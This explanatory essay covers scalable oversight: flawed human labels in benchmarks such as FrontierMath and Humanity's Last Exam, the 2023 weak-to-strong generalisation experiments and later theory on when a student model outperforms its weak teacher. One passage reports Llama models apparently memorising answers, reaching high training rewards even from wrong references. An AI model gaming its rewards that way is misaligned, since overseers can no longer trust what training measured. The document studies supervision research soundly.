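Human labels can contain errors even in benchmarks, whose writers often have expertise and plenty of time. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original set.

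Physics benchmarks have similar faults. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists trace the cause of 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model. On four of the benchmarks, they examined only questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong, so 194 out of 308 is not the share of all questions with faults. But they checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which condensed matter researchers wrote, and found 30 faulty.

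Many of these faults were ambiguities. One question asked for the energy of a system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the resulting answers differ by a factor of four. The question's writer probably knew which one they meant and didn't notice the omission. After repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on CMT-Benchmark rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, has needed even more repairs. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), experts revised 1,143 items. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on those where the original question or answer was wrong.

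Less specialised benchmarks also contain many bad labels, although some of the estimates come from models. *SALUS* (2026) puts the annotation error rate at about 37% in BIRD and 27% in Spider, two collections of questions that models must turn into database queries. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that an auditing model marked 26.6% of the test labels in a benchmark of medical calculations as likely errors. Physicians agreed with the model in all seven reviews, but a model that was right only two-thirds of the time would still get the same result about 6% of the time.

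Models' answers can reveal bad labels even when nobody asks a model to look for them. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) applied a statistical method from educational testing to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. The method estimates each test-taker's ability and how the chance of answering each question correctly varies with ability, so it can pick out questions on which the ablest test-takers are repeatedly marked wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious labels, 95% turned out to be bad.

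Preference labels are harder to audit. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a check of HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences between answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of the test labels to be mistakes, but at least two of three models agreed on only 118 of them, and all three on only 38. Some of the disputed labels may be slips, but others may record what the labeller really preferred, in which case a model's disagreement reflects only a different preference.

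Thorough human audits are rarely practical. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a review of the labels in one collection of scanned documents that took seven annotators about two years. So a model is often used to flag suspicious labels, and an expert decides whether they are wrong. Experts seem to do this well, since a specific objection is much easier to check than a whole question. But if they see the model's answer first, they may defer to it, as the fact-checkers did. Their agreement is more convincing when they reached their own answer before seeing the model's.

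### A proof that nobody can read

People can sometimes supervise work that is far too long for them to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 85,000 hours to read it, or more than 40 working years. Lean checked every step. The two communities, which maintain Lean and its mathematics library, certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks.

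People still have to check the formal statement at the top, which is short but can be wrong. Epoch AI announced a set of mathematical problems with 68 such statements, 18 of them written by AI, and warns that errors may remain.

When a program can check a proof, a reader's ability to follow the argument matters very little. The same approach can work for other tasks if somebody can define correctness in a form that a program can check. Nobody knows how to do that for a policy report or most medical advice.

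### Where people are weak now

People who make many mistakes are weak supervisors only if a model could do better. The evidence shows that a model could do better than online workers who check facts, non-experts who judge claims about unfamiliar science, and experienced contractors who look for planted bugs in short programs. The same is true of some more unusual tasks, such as guessing the gender of a text's author, on which annotators scored 60% in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. In the reading experiment, three minutes was too little time for a long passage, but people with enough time supplied the correct answers, so the weakness came from the working conditions.

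A single expert's answer key for closed questions in advanced mathematics and physics is now hard to trust without a second check. Strong models solve most of the repaired questions, so they are probably already better than many individual experts at producing the reference answers. It is less clear whether they are also better at judging someone else's answer, because many of the faults came from badly worded questions, and wording a question precisely is a separate skill.

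People still do better than models on some tasks. For *EuroExec* (2026), experts spent more than 4,000 hours evaluating models on 413 decisions like those European executives face. Human experts solved over 90% of them, while the best models tested, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, solved about half. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. People can also be better judges on part of a task even when the model is better overall. On the 280 sentences where Google DeepMind's fact-checking model was least certain, a majority vote of people working alone was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model.

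Doctors who grade medical answers and professionals who compare finished work are somewhere in between. They disagree often enough that one person's label is unreliable, but without ground truth their disagreement doesn't show that a model would judge better. It is still only an expectation that people are weak judges of million-line programs, long policy reports and advice whose results take years to appear, but it is a reasonable one given how much trouble they have with a 5,000-token passage and a short Python program.

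## The 2023 weak-to-strong experiments

Nobody has ground truth for tasks that people cannot judge, so Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested weak supervision with a small language model in place of the person and a large one in place of a future model that surpasses people. The small model makes real mistakes on tasks with known answers, and the researchers can hold back those answers until the end.

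The large model will not necessarily end up better than the small one, since training rewards it for matching the small model's labels, including the wrong ones. The researchers hoped that the labels would only have to draw out knowledge already in a large base model. They use the term *weak-to-strong generalisation* for cases where a strong *student* trained on a weak *teacher*'s labels outperforms that teacher.

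### How the experiment works

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, with the same general design and pretraining data. The largest was GPT-4 itself, and pretraining compute varied across the models by a factor of about ten million. A "GPT-2-level" teacher is a small model from this family with roughly GPT-2's ability, not GPT-2 itself.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a proposed answer to a school science question is correct. The researchers split the questions into two halves and fine-tune the small model on the first half, using ground-truth labels. This model, now the teacher, labels the second half. It has not seen those questions before, so its labels reflect what it can work out rather than what it has memorised. Each label is a probability, such as 0.7 that the answer is correct.

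Next, the researchers fine-tune a large base model, the student, on the second half, using only the teacher's labels. In the simplest version, which they call *naive* fine-tuning, they train the student only to match every label as closely as possible.

Finally, the researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same large base model on ground truth. All three models then answer the same test questions, and the researchers grade the answers against ground truth. The
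score of the model trained on ground truth is the *ceiling*.

### Performance gap recovered

The main measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.6. PGR is 0 if the student does the same as the teacher, 1 if it matches the ceiling model, and negative if it does worse than the teacher.

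A higher PGR does not necessarily mean a better model, because PGR compares each student with its own ceiling. In a side experiment, AlexNet, an old image-recognition model with an accuracy of 56.6%, labelled pictures for two newer image models. The less capable one reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. The more capable one was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 42%.

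PGR also becomes erratic when the ceiling is barely above the teacher. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on public preference datasets. In one experiment, a student beat its teacher by 1.71 percentage points and had a PGR of 32%. In another, the gain was 1.72 points but the PGR was 662%, because the ceiling was only about a quarter of a point above the teacher.

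### Language tasks, chess and preferences

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment in three settings.

| Setting | What the model receives | What it has to predict | Source of the ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | A question with a proposed answer, or a short text | One of two labels, such as correct or incorrect | Existing public datasets |
| Chess puzzles | The moves that led to a position | The best next move | The puzzle's solution on the website lichess.org |
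| Reward modelling | A conversation and two possible replies | Which reply a labeller preferred | The comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models |

The language tasks cover ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects. The researchers balanced the two labels in each dataset, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. For chess, the teacher and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles, and only the first move of the solution counted. The base models had already seen many games between fairly good players during pretraining.

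Reward modelling is the setting closest to real preference labelling. The researchers used the labellers' choices as ground truth, so they treated human labels as correct even though labellers often disagree. They measured how well the student predicted those choices, but did not train a chat model with the resulting rewards.

### Results of naive fine-tuning

Students almost always did better than their teachers, but the size of the improvement varied greatly. On the language tasks, PGR was above 20% even when pretraining the student had taken many thousands of times more computation than pretraining the teacher. PGR rose with both teacher size and student size, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The rise with student size is encouraging because the gap between people and models will presumably widen.

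EleutherAI, an open-model research group, found the same basic effect when it repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. The student outperformed the teacher on all 21 language datasets where scores were not already close to perfect.

On the chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest teachers and above 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend on the language tasks. Some students with very weak teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same large model without fine-tuning, so a developer would have done better not to use those labels. PGR does not capture this because its formula leaves out the large model's performance before fine-tuning.

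Reward modelling, the setting that most resembles the labelling of chat data, gave the poorest result. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller than the student. Burns and colleagues plot accuracies between roughly 60% and 72% for this setting, so a student that recovers a tenth of the gap improves on its teacher by about one percentage point.

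"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggests that base models may not naturally represent the comparison between two replies as they do, for example, the mood of a text. There may also be a simpler reason. Preference labels partly record what a company wants from its assistant, which a base model can't learn from pretraining. If the small teacher hasn't learned it properly either, the student can't learn it from the teacher's labels.

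The 10% figure may not hold for other preference data. When Le and colleagues used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to teach one with 8 billion, the naive student beat its teacher on all six datasets, with PGRs from 32% to 146%. Unlike the base models in the 2023 experiments, both Llama models had already learned to follow instructions, which may have helped. But with a similar pair of Qwen models, the student did worse than its teacher on three of the six. These uneven results make it hard to predict how well weak preference labels will work in a new project.

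Le and colleagues also tested whether students could judge preferences from datasets they had not trained on. On average, naive students were 1.0 percentage point below the ceiling on their own dataset and 6.4 points below it on others of the same broad kind. Weak labels explain only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points. Most of the shortfall would remain if the students had trained on ground truth, because different groups of labellers mean somewhat different things by "helpful".

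### The confidence loss

Naive fine-tuning pushes the student towards the teacher's label even when the student's own answer was right. Burns and colleagues reduced this pressure with an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which rewards the student for sticking to its own answers. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, and theirs is

$$L_{\text{conf}}(f) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

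Here $x$ is one example, $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the label should be "correct", and $f_w(x)$ is the teacher's. The term $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own answer turned into a firm verdict, 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty for missing a target. For a target $q$ it equals

$$-q \log f(x) - (1-q)\log\big(1-f(x)\big)$$

and is smallest when $f(x) = q$. The first part of the loss therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's label, and the second pulls it towards its own verdict. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them, and with $\alpha = 0$ the method is the same as naive fine-tuning.

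The two parts are equivalent to a single target, $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$. Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.8 to an answer being correct, the teacher assigns 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. Naive fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3, which would change its prediction to incorrect. The student's 0.8 is above the threshold, so $\hat f_t(x) = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is then $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student still predicts that the answer is correct, with slightly more confidence.

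The weight on the student's own answers starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The teacher's labels dominate at the beginning, while the student is still learning what the task is. After that, the largest students' own answers make up three-quarters of each training target, and the paper's best-known result comes from these students.

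A student could satisfy the second part of the loss by giving the same verdict on everything. To prevent this, the researchers reset the threshold for every batch so that exactly half the examples counted as "correct". Half was about the right proportion because they had balanced the data. Resetting the threshold made little difference on most datasets but a large difference on a few. The method is practical only for tasks with few possible answers. In a real labelling project, developers would also have to estimate the right proportion from the weak labels.

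With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student almost reached the ceiling. Burns and colleagues wrote in their announcement that GPT-4 trained with a GPT-2-level teacher typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which is far better than the teacher but still noticeably below GPT-4's full ability.

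The confidence loss was slightly harmful for smaller students, and it did not work on ChatGPT's preference data. Later tests also found little or no benefit. In EleutherAI's experiment, it beat the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was small and could be due to chance ($p = 0.135$). EleutherAI points out that its student was much smaller than GPT-4 and that the 2023 results also showed little benefit at that size. Le and colleagues tested the confidence loss on twelve combinations of preference dataset and model pair, and it did better than naive fine-tuning in six and worse in six.

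These failures are unsurprising because the loss reinforces the student's answers whether they are right or wrong. The loss should help when a large student's answers are usually better than its teacher's, as they probably were on the language tasks. If the student has learned only roughly what the labellers wanted, making it more confident will not teach it the rest.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

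Another method, *bootstrapping*, replaces one large step with several small ones. The smallest model labels examples for a somewhat larger one, which then labels new examples for an even larger one. For chess, Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the first teacher and the final student and used 50,000 new puzzles in each round.

Chess suited this test because PGR there was high for small gaps and close to zero for large ones. As a hypothetical example, a teacher solves 20% of puzzles, and three larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If the teacher labels directly for the largest model and PGR is 5%, the student reaches 23%. If each model instead labels for the next larger one, with a PGR of 40% at each step, the students reach 28%, then 41%, then 56%. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a student trained on a weaker model's labels teaches as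 well as any other model with the same score.

In the real experiment, bootstrapping improved PGR, especially for the largest students. With naive fine-tuning, accuracy levelled off as the students grew, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. Early tests found only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. The researchers think this is because large gaps between supervisor and student did no particular harm in those settings, so avoiding them helped less.

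People could first train a model only slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to help train the next one. This idea is older than these experiments. Each model learns from the previous one's mistakes as well as its knowledge. In the 2024 version of the paper, Burns and colleagues leave open whether repeated rounds would lead to "model collapse", in which models deteriorate because they learn from other models' output.

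### Fine-tuning on conversations without labels

The method that helped most in reward modelling adds no labels. If base models do not readily represent what makes one reply better than another, training them on the text of many replies might help them do so. Earlier research had similarly found that a model trained only to predict the text of online reviews also developed an internal representation of whether a review was favourable.

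Burns and colleagues therefore first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the replies that labellers had rejected, without showing it which ones the labellers preferred. They then fine-tuned it on the teacher's labels as before. The extra step also improved models trained on ground truth, so they used these improved models as the ceiling. PGR still rose by 10 to 20 percentage points against this higher ceiling. The text may have helped the student because people or stronger models had written some of the replies.

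The researchers reached a PGR of 30% to 40% by also stopping training when the student's accuracy was highest. Accuracy often peaked partway through training and then fell as the student began to copy the teacher's errors. The researchers call this early stopping "cheating" because they could find the peak only by checking against ground truth, which a project with only weak labels would not have.

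Without that advantage, their best method recovered less than half of the gap in reward modelling. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning four earlier methods on public chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. AI agents later devised methods that recovered 97%.

The 2023 team tried several other standard techniques, including limiting how far the student's parameters could move, using losses designed for unreliable labels, and training on rephrased questions. Most made no consistent difference, though the team did not tune them thoroughly.

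### Fewer labels, but correct ones

The researchers also tested small amounts of correct supervision, which may be more useful to a labelling project than a large amount of weak supervision. On seven of the language tasks, they put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. For the largest models, this worked about as well as naive fine-tuning on a whole training set of weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still usually did better than prompting. The comparison may overstate how well prompting works, because the models' pretraining data probably included similar tasks.

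Weak labels and ground truth can also complement each other. The researchers used ground truth to train a simple classifier on a large base model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while reading an example. The classifier averaged 72% on a subset of the language tasks. When they first fine-tuned the large model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier, again trained with ground truth, averaged 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on ground truth gave 82%. The weak labels had evidently made the right distinction easier to read from the activations, even though a model trained on them alone scored lower.

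A supervisor might also label only the easy examples, but label them correctly. Chess is a good way to test this because every puzzle on lichess.org has a difficulty rating based on how well people solve it. Models trained only on easy puzzles improved on the test set as a whole, and often on puzzles moderately harder than any they had trained on. But on puzzles rated 2000 or above, they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

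On the language tasks, accuracy generally rose when the training set included harder examples, but large models often did well with easy ones alone. Training only on easy examples may therefore be reasonable when the model's tasks will be only somewhat harder than those people can label. The chess results give little reason to expect this approach to help with the hardest tasks, where people most need it.

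### What the researchers concluded

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues wrote that "naive RLHF will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". In the 2024 conference version, they changed "will likely" to "may". The softer wording fits the evidence better. The strongest support for the claim is the performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 10% in reward modelling, but that result comes from one private dataset, and the experiment left out the reinforcement learning that would normally follow. The experiment also used small models as teachers. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may copy human errors more easily than a student model copies a small model's errors, and that superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out than knowledge already present in human writing.

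Their other main conclusion, a more hopeful one, was that fairly simple methods can greatly improve on naive fine-tuning. But they describe these methods as proofs of concept and do not yet recommend using them in practice. None worked well in all three settings, and the researchers needed ground truth to tell which one worked where. They checked their methods against it many times during development, although they set GPT-4 and about half the language tasks aside until the end. People supervising a superhuman model could not make such checks. EleutherAI therefore argues that even if a model generalises well from weak labels, someone still has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

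Burns and colleagues do not recommend replacing human labellers with models. In their experiments, the small model stands in for a person, and students trained on its labels generally did worse than models trained on ground truth. In reward modelling, the ground truth was human preference labels, so the result there shows what a company might lose by replacing those labels with a much weaker model's. The experiments do not test labels from a model that judges better than people do, which is the kind of model a developer who wanted to replace human labellers would now use.

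Burns and colleagues suggest one practical milestone that would not need people: training GPT-4 to follow instructions using only GPT-3-level supervision. They write that this would make the process simpler and cheaper, but they did not report having done it. In the longer term, they still hope to start from human labels, using weak human supervision to train a reward model or safety classifier that is more accurate than its supervisors. Developers would then use that model to train others.

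## Why a student can outperform its teacher, and whether a human teacher is the same

Training on weak labels rewards a student only for matching its teacher, so we need to explain why a student that outperforms its teacher departs from the wrong labels more often than from the right ones. The explanation affects how far the 2023 results apply to human teachers, because a large model might find human mistakes easier to copy than those of a small model.

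### Elicitation and imitation

Suppose a small teacher model labels 1,000 proposed answers to science questions and gets 700 right. A student that judges every answer correctly contradicts 300 of those labels, while a student that predicts the teacher's labels contradicts none. With unlimited data, training would therefore favour imitation, and the student would be exactly as accurate as its teacher.

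Burns and colleagues hoped for *elicitation* instead, where the labels only show which of the student's existing abilities to use. They reason that a model able to write complicated code should also have some ability to tell whether the code does what the user asked. Fine-tuning is short, and a base model trained on a great deal of science text may need only a small adjustment to judge science answers. The small model's particular mistakes probably take longer to learn because they are new to the base model.

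### What the students copied

The students' progress during training fits this explanation. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of its first pass through the training data. Overfitting usually comes from memorising repeated examples, but these students had seen each example at most once, so they must have been learning general patterns in the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points.

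Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and teacher gave the same answer to test questions. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which can only happen if the student repeats some of the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher gets 70 of 100 questions right and the student agrees with it on 80, they share at least ten wrong answers. The student can still be more accurate than the teacher. If each question has two possible labels, and the student matches 66 of the teacher's 70 correct answers and 14 of its 30 wrong ones, then it is right on the other 16 questions the teacher got wrong, for a total of 66 + 16 = 82.

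Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes on the language tasks, even though a larger network can fit more complicated patterns. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. Earlier research on distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions, found something similar.

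Prompting gives separate evidence for elicitation. When the researchers put five examples with the weak teacher's labels into the prompt, the largest models did at least as well as models fine-tuned naively on all of the teacher's labels. Five labels, some of them wrong, can't teach a model much science, so the models must already have had most of the knowledge. Smaller models did poorly with the same prompts. Label quality still mattered, because five correct labels gave better results.

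The same paper describes an experiment that controlled the kind of mistake in the labels. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers on the numbers that a mid-sized model computes when it reads a science question. The teacher could use only some of the numbers and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher perfectly, and it hardly improved on the teacher. The researchers also made equally accurate labels by flipping correct ones at random, and a student trained on those became much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 of the numbers. The student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

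### Errors that the student cannot reproduce

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for tasks where the model predicts a number, such as a quality score. They measure the error $E$ between two sets of predictions as the average squared difference. Their main theorem states that

$$E(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le E(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - E(\text{student}, \text{teacher}).$$

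If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the trained student still differs from the teacher by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The theorem needs three assumptions. Fine-tuning must find the closest match to the teacher among all the functions the student could learn. The true function must be one of these. These functions must also form a convex set, which means that if the student can learn two functions, it can learn any weighted average of them. The set is convex if developers adjust only the last linear layer of a network.

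The proof treats every function as a point, with $E$ as the squared distance between points. The functions that the student can learn form a region that contains the truth, and the student ends up at the point in this region nearest to the teacher. In the triangle formed by student, teacher and truth, the angle at the student must be at least 90°, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

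The theorem is useful partly because measuring the disagreement between student and teacher doesn't require ground truth. In tests on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain was close to this disagreement. The theorem also shows why extra capacity does not automatically help. A student that can reproduce its teacher perfectly no longer disagrees with it after training, so it has no guaranteed gain.

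If the student cannot represent the truth exactly, the bound gets an extra term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the student's lowest possible error. Even an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 gives a term of around 0.1, which could cancel the whole gain in the example above. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. It also gives a similar bound for a weighted combination of several strong models when the student's functions do not form a convex set, with an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. The functions a fully fine-tuned language model can learn are generally not convex, so neither result directly covers the GPT-4 experiments.

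A teacher's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how useful its labels will be. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study linear students and divide a teacher's error into a part that the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part that it filters out. They give an example in which the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, which makes it worse than its teacher in the second. This could happen if, for instance, the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels and inherits 1 from the teacher in the first situation and 4 in the second.

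Teachers may also contribute knowledge. In the 2023 experiments, the teacher had trained on ground truth for the task and the student had not, so the teacher could have knowledge that the student lacked. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% and reaches 75%. The paper attributes such gains to complementary knowledge, whereas under pure elicitation the teacher's knowledge would be irrelevant once the student had identified the task. It tests whether the similarity between teacher and student predicts the gains across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. According to Li and Cai, this research found that the gains depend on how well teacher and student complement each other, as well as on the teacher's accuracy.

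### Wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can correct a teacher's labels and also do well on examples that the teacher leaves unlabelled. The teacher in the paper is a crude rule for labelling film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. Otherwise it gives no label.

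A student that only counts words could learn this rule exactly by giving weight to those two words and ignoring all the others. It would repeat every mistake and have no basis for judging the remaining reviews. A student that represents the meaning of a review would instead treat paraphrases alike. A negative review that mentions an "incredible waste of time" gets the wrong label, but it has close paraphrases that use "horrible" and get the right one. To fit the wrong label, this student would have to contradict the correct labels on those paraphrases.

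Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the student's error. Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error rate on reviews of one kind, such as negative ones, and $d$ the share of them on which the student departs from the teacher. The number $c$ measures how well the correctly labelled reviews connect to the wrongly labelled ones. Any sufficiently large group that contains a share $p$ of the correctly labelled reviews must have neighbours among at least a share $cp$ of the wrongly labelled ones. If the student always treats neighbouring reviews alike, its error is at most

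$$d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

The student was a linear classifier built on SentenceBERT, a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Of the negative reviews it labelled, the rule got 11% wrong, while the student got only 4% of them wrong, even in the worst of five training runs. The connection there was strong, with $c$ about 0.85. For positive reviews, $c$ was only about 0.50. The rule was wrong on 33% of those it labelled and the student on 35% in its worst run, so the student made no overall improvement. On the reviews the rule left unlabelled, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, much better than guessing.

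Estimating $c$ requires knowing which labels are wrong, so a supervisor without ground truth cannot use the theory to predict that a student will outperform its teacher. The theory can still explain such a result afterwards.

### Learning the style along with the mistakes

In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) are less optimistic about training directly on weak labels. They treat a language model as a mixture of *concepts*, or ways of answering, and weak labels as corrupted examples of the concept the developer wants. In one experiment, the small model Falcon 7B teaches GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answers in character but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. A student trained on many such answers learns both the pirate voice and the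 unreliable facts.

Keeping the student close to its original state does not solve the problem, because the original model doesn't talk like a pirate. Let $\epsilon_w^2$ be the teacher's squared bias, $\epsilon_s^2$ the squared bias of the original strong model, and $\eta$ the strength of the pull towards the original model. In their linear version of the problem, the student's expected error is at least

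$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \epsilon_w^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \epsilon_s^2.$$

If both squared biases are 1, the best setting is $\eta = 1$, and the error is still at least 0.5.

They recommend putting several of the weak examples into the strong model's prompt, letting it write new answers, and training on those. GPT-3.5 then names Paul Newman in a pirate voice. Under their assumptions, the chance that the strong model infers the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of weak examples. But they also assume that the teacher's errors don't resemble any other concept the model knows. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), however, finds that three approaches, including training on weak labels, all fall short in its own framework. The alternative it proposes has better theoretical properties but is impractical to implement.

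Somerstep and colleagues also criticise the comparison between student and teacher that Burns and colleagues emphasise. They argue that a student should have to outperform both its teacher and the strong model without any weak supervision. Naive fine-tuning often does not meet this standard. When they trained GPT-3.5 on small models' solutions to mathematics problems, it often became substantially worse at mathematics.

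The theories disagree mainly because they assume different things about whether the student can reproduce the teacher's errors. The form of the labels probably matters too, because a written answer contains facts, reasoning and style that the student can copy, whereas a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives it much less to copy. The optimistic results may therefore apply better to judgements than to demonstrations.

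### How much depends on pretraining

If weak labels mostly draw out knowledge a model already has, they should work badly on a model that knows little. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with copies of two base models saved throughout pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The teacher, a model with about 1 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, and each copy learned from those labels. The earliest copies, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform the teacher. Later copies improved and eventually surpassed it, after which their accuracy levelled off and fluctuated.

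Yao and colleagues also found that the students did better when a linear classifier could already make the right distinction from the base model's internal activations. The relationship was very strong for Pythia on the harmlessness data ($R^2 \approx 0.90$). This is partly a result of the design, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on top of frozen models. A fully fine-tuned student might depend less on how the base model represents that distinction.

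In their mathematical analysis of a simplified setting, a student that starts from random parameters learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, while one that starts close enough to the truth improves until the teacher's bias prevents further progress. They represent pretraining with a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the data varies most, which is far simpler than training a language model. Other theoretical studies have found weak-to-strong gains without any pretraining, though under special conditions.

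Pretraining also helps explain why wrong rewards damage some models much more than others. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. To corrupt a reward, they replaced the correct reference answer with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the references wrong, most models did nearly as well as with none wrong. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with 70% wrong. The Llama models deteriorated on these subjects when 50% or more were wrong, as did the Qwen models on the graph puzzles, which rarely appear in pretraining data.

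A test with very little data also points to elicitation. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose earlier training included an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text, was trained on eight problems with correct rewards. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 29.7 percentage points before its training reward levelled off. At the same point in training, a run with 2,048 problems had improved no more on average. Eight problems cannot teach a model much mathematics, but the model may have learned from them how to present its answers as the test requires.

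The Llama models reached high training rewards sooner but generalised less well to new problems. On mathematics, their rewards rose almost equally fast whether the reference answers were right or wrong. A judge model also often rated the reasoning in their correct answers as not supporting the conclusion. Rahman and colleagues infer that these models were memorising answers.

To give Llama what it lacked, they then continued the pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. With 70% of the references wrong, this version improved on new problems, whereas a version without the extra pretraining made no meaningful progress. Extra pretraining followed by fine-tuning on final solutions alone brought only modest gains. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between Qwen and Llama, because these versions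 all started from the same model.

### What the student has already read

The student's dependence on pretraining weakens the analogy with human teachers, a problem that Burns and colleagues call *pretraining leakage*. GPT-4's pretraining data probably included many science questions like those in the experiment, with good answers written by people. The weak labels only had to elicit the kind of knowledge that was already in that data. A model that surpasses people may have acquired its most important knowledge in other ways, for example by reinforcement learning. Nobody has written down the answers that such a model should give, so they may be harder to elicit.

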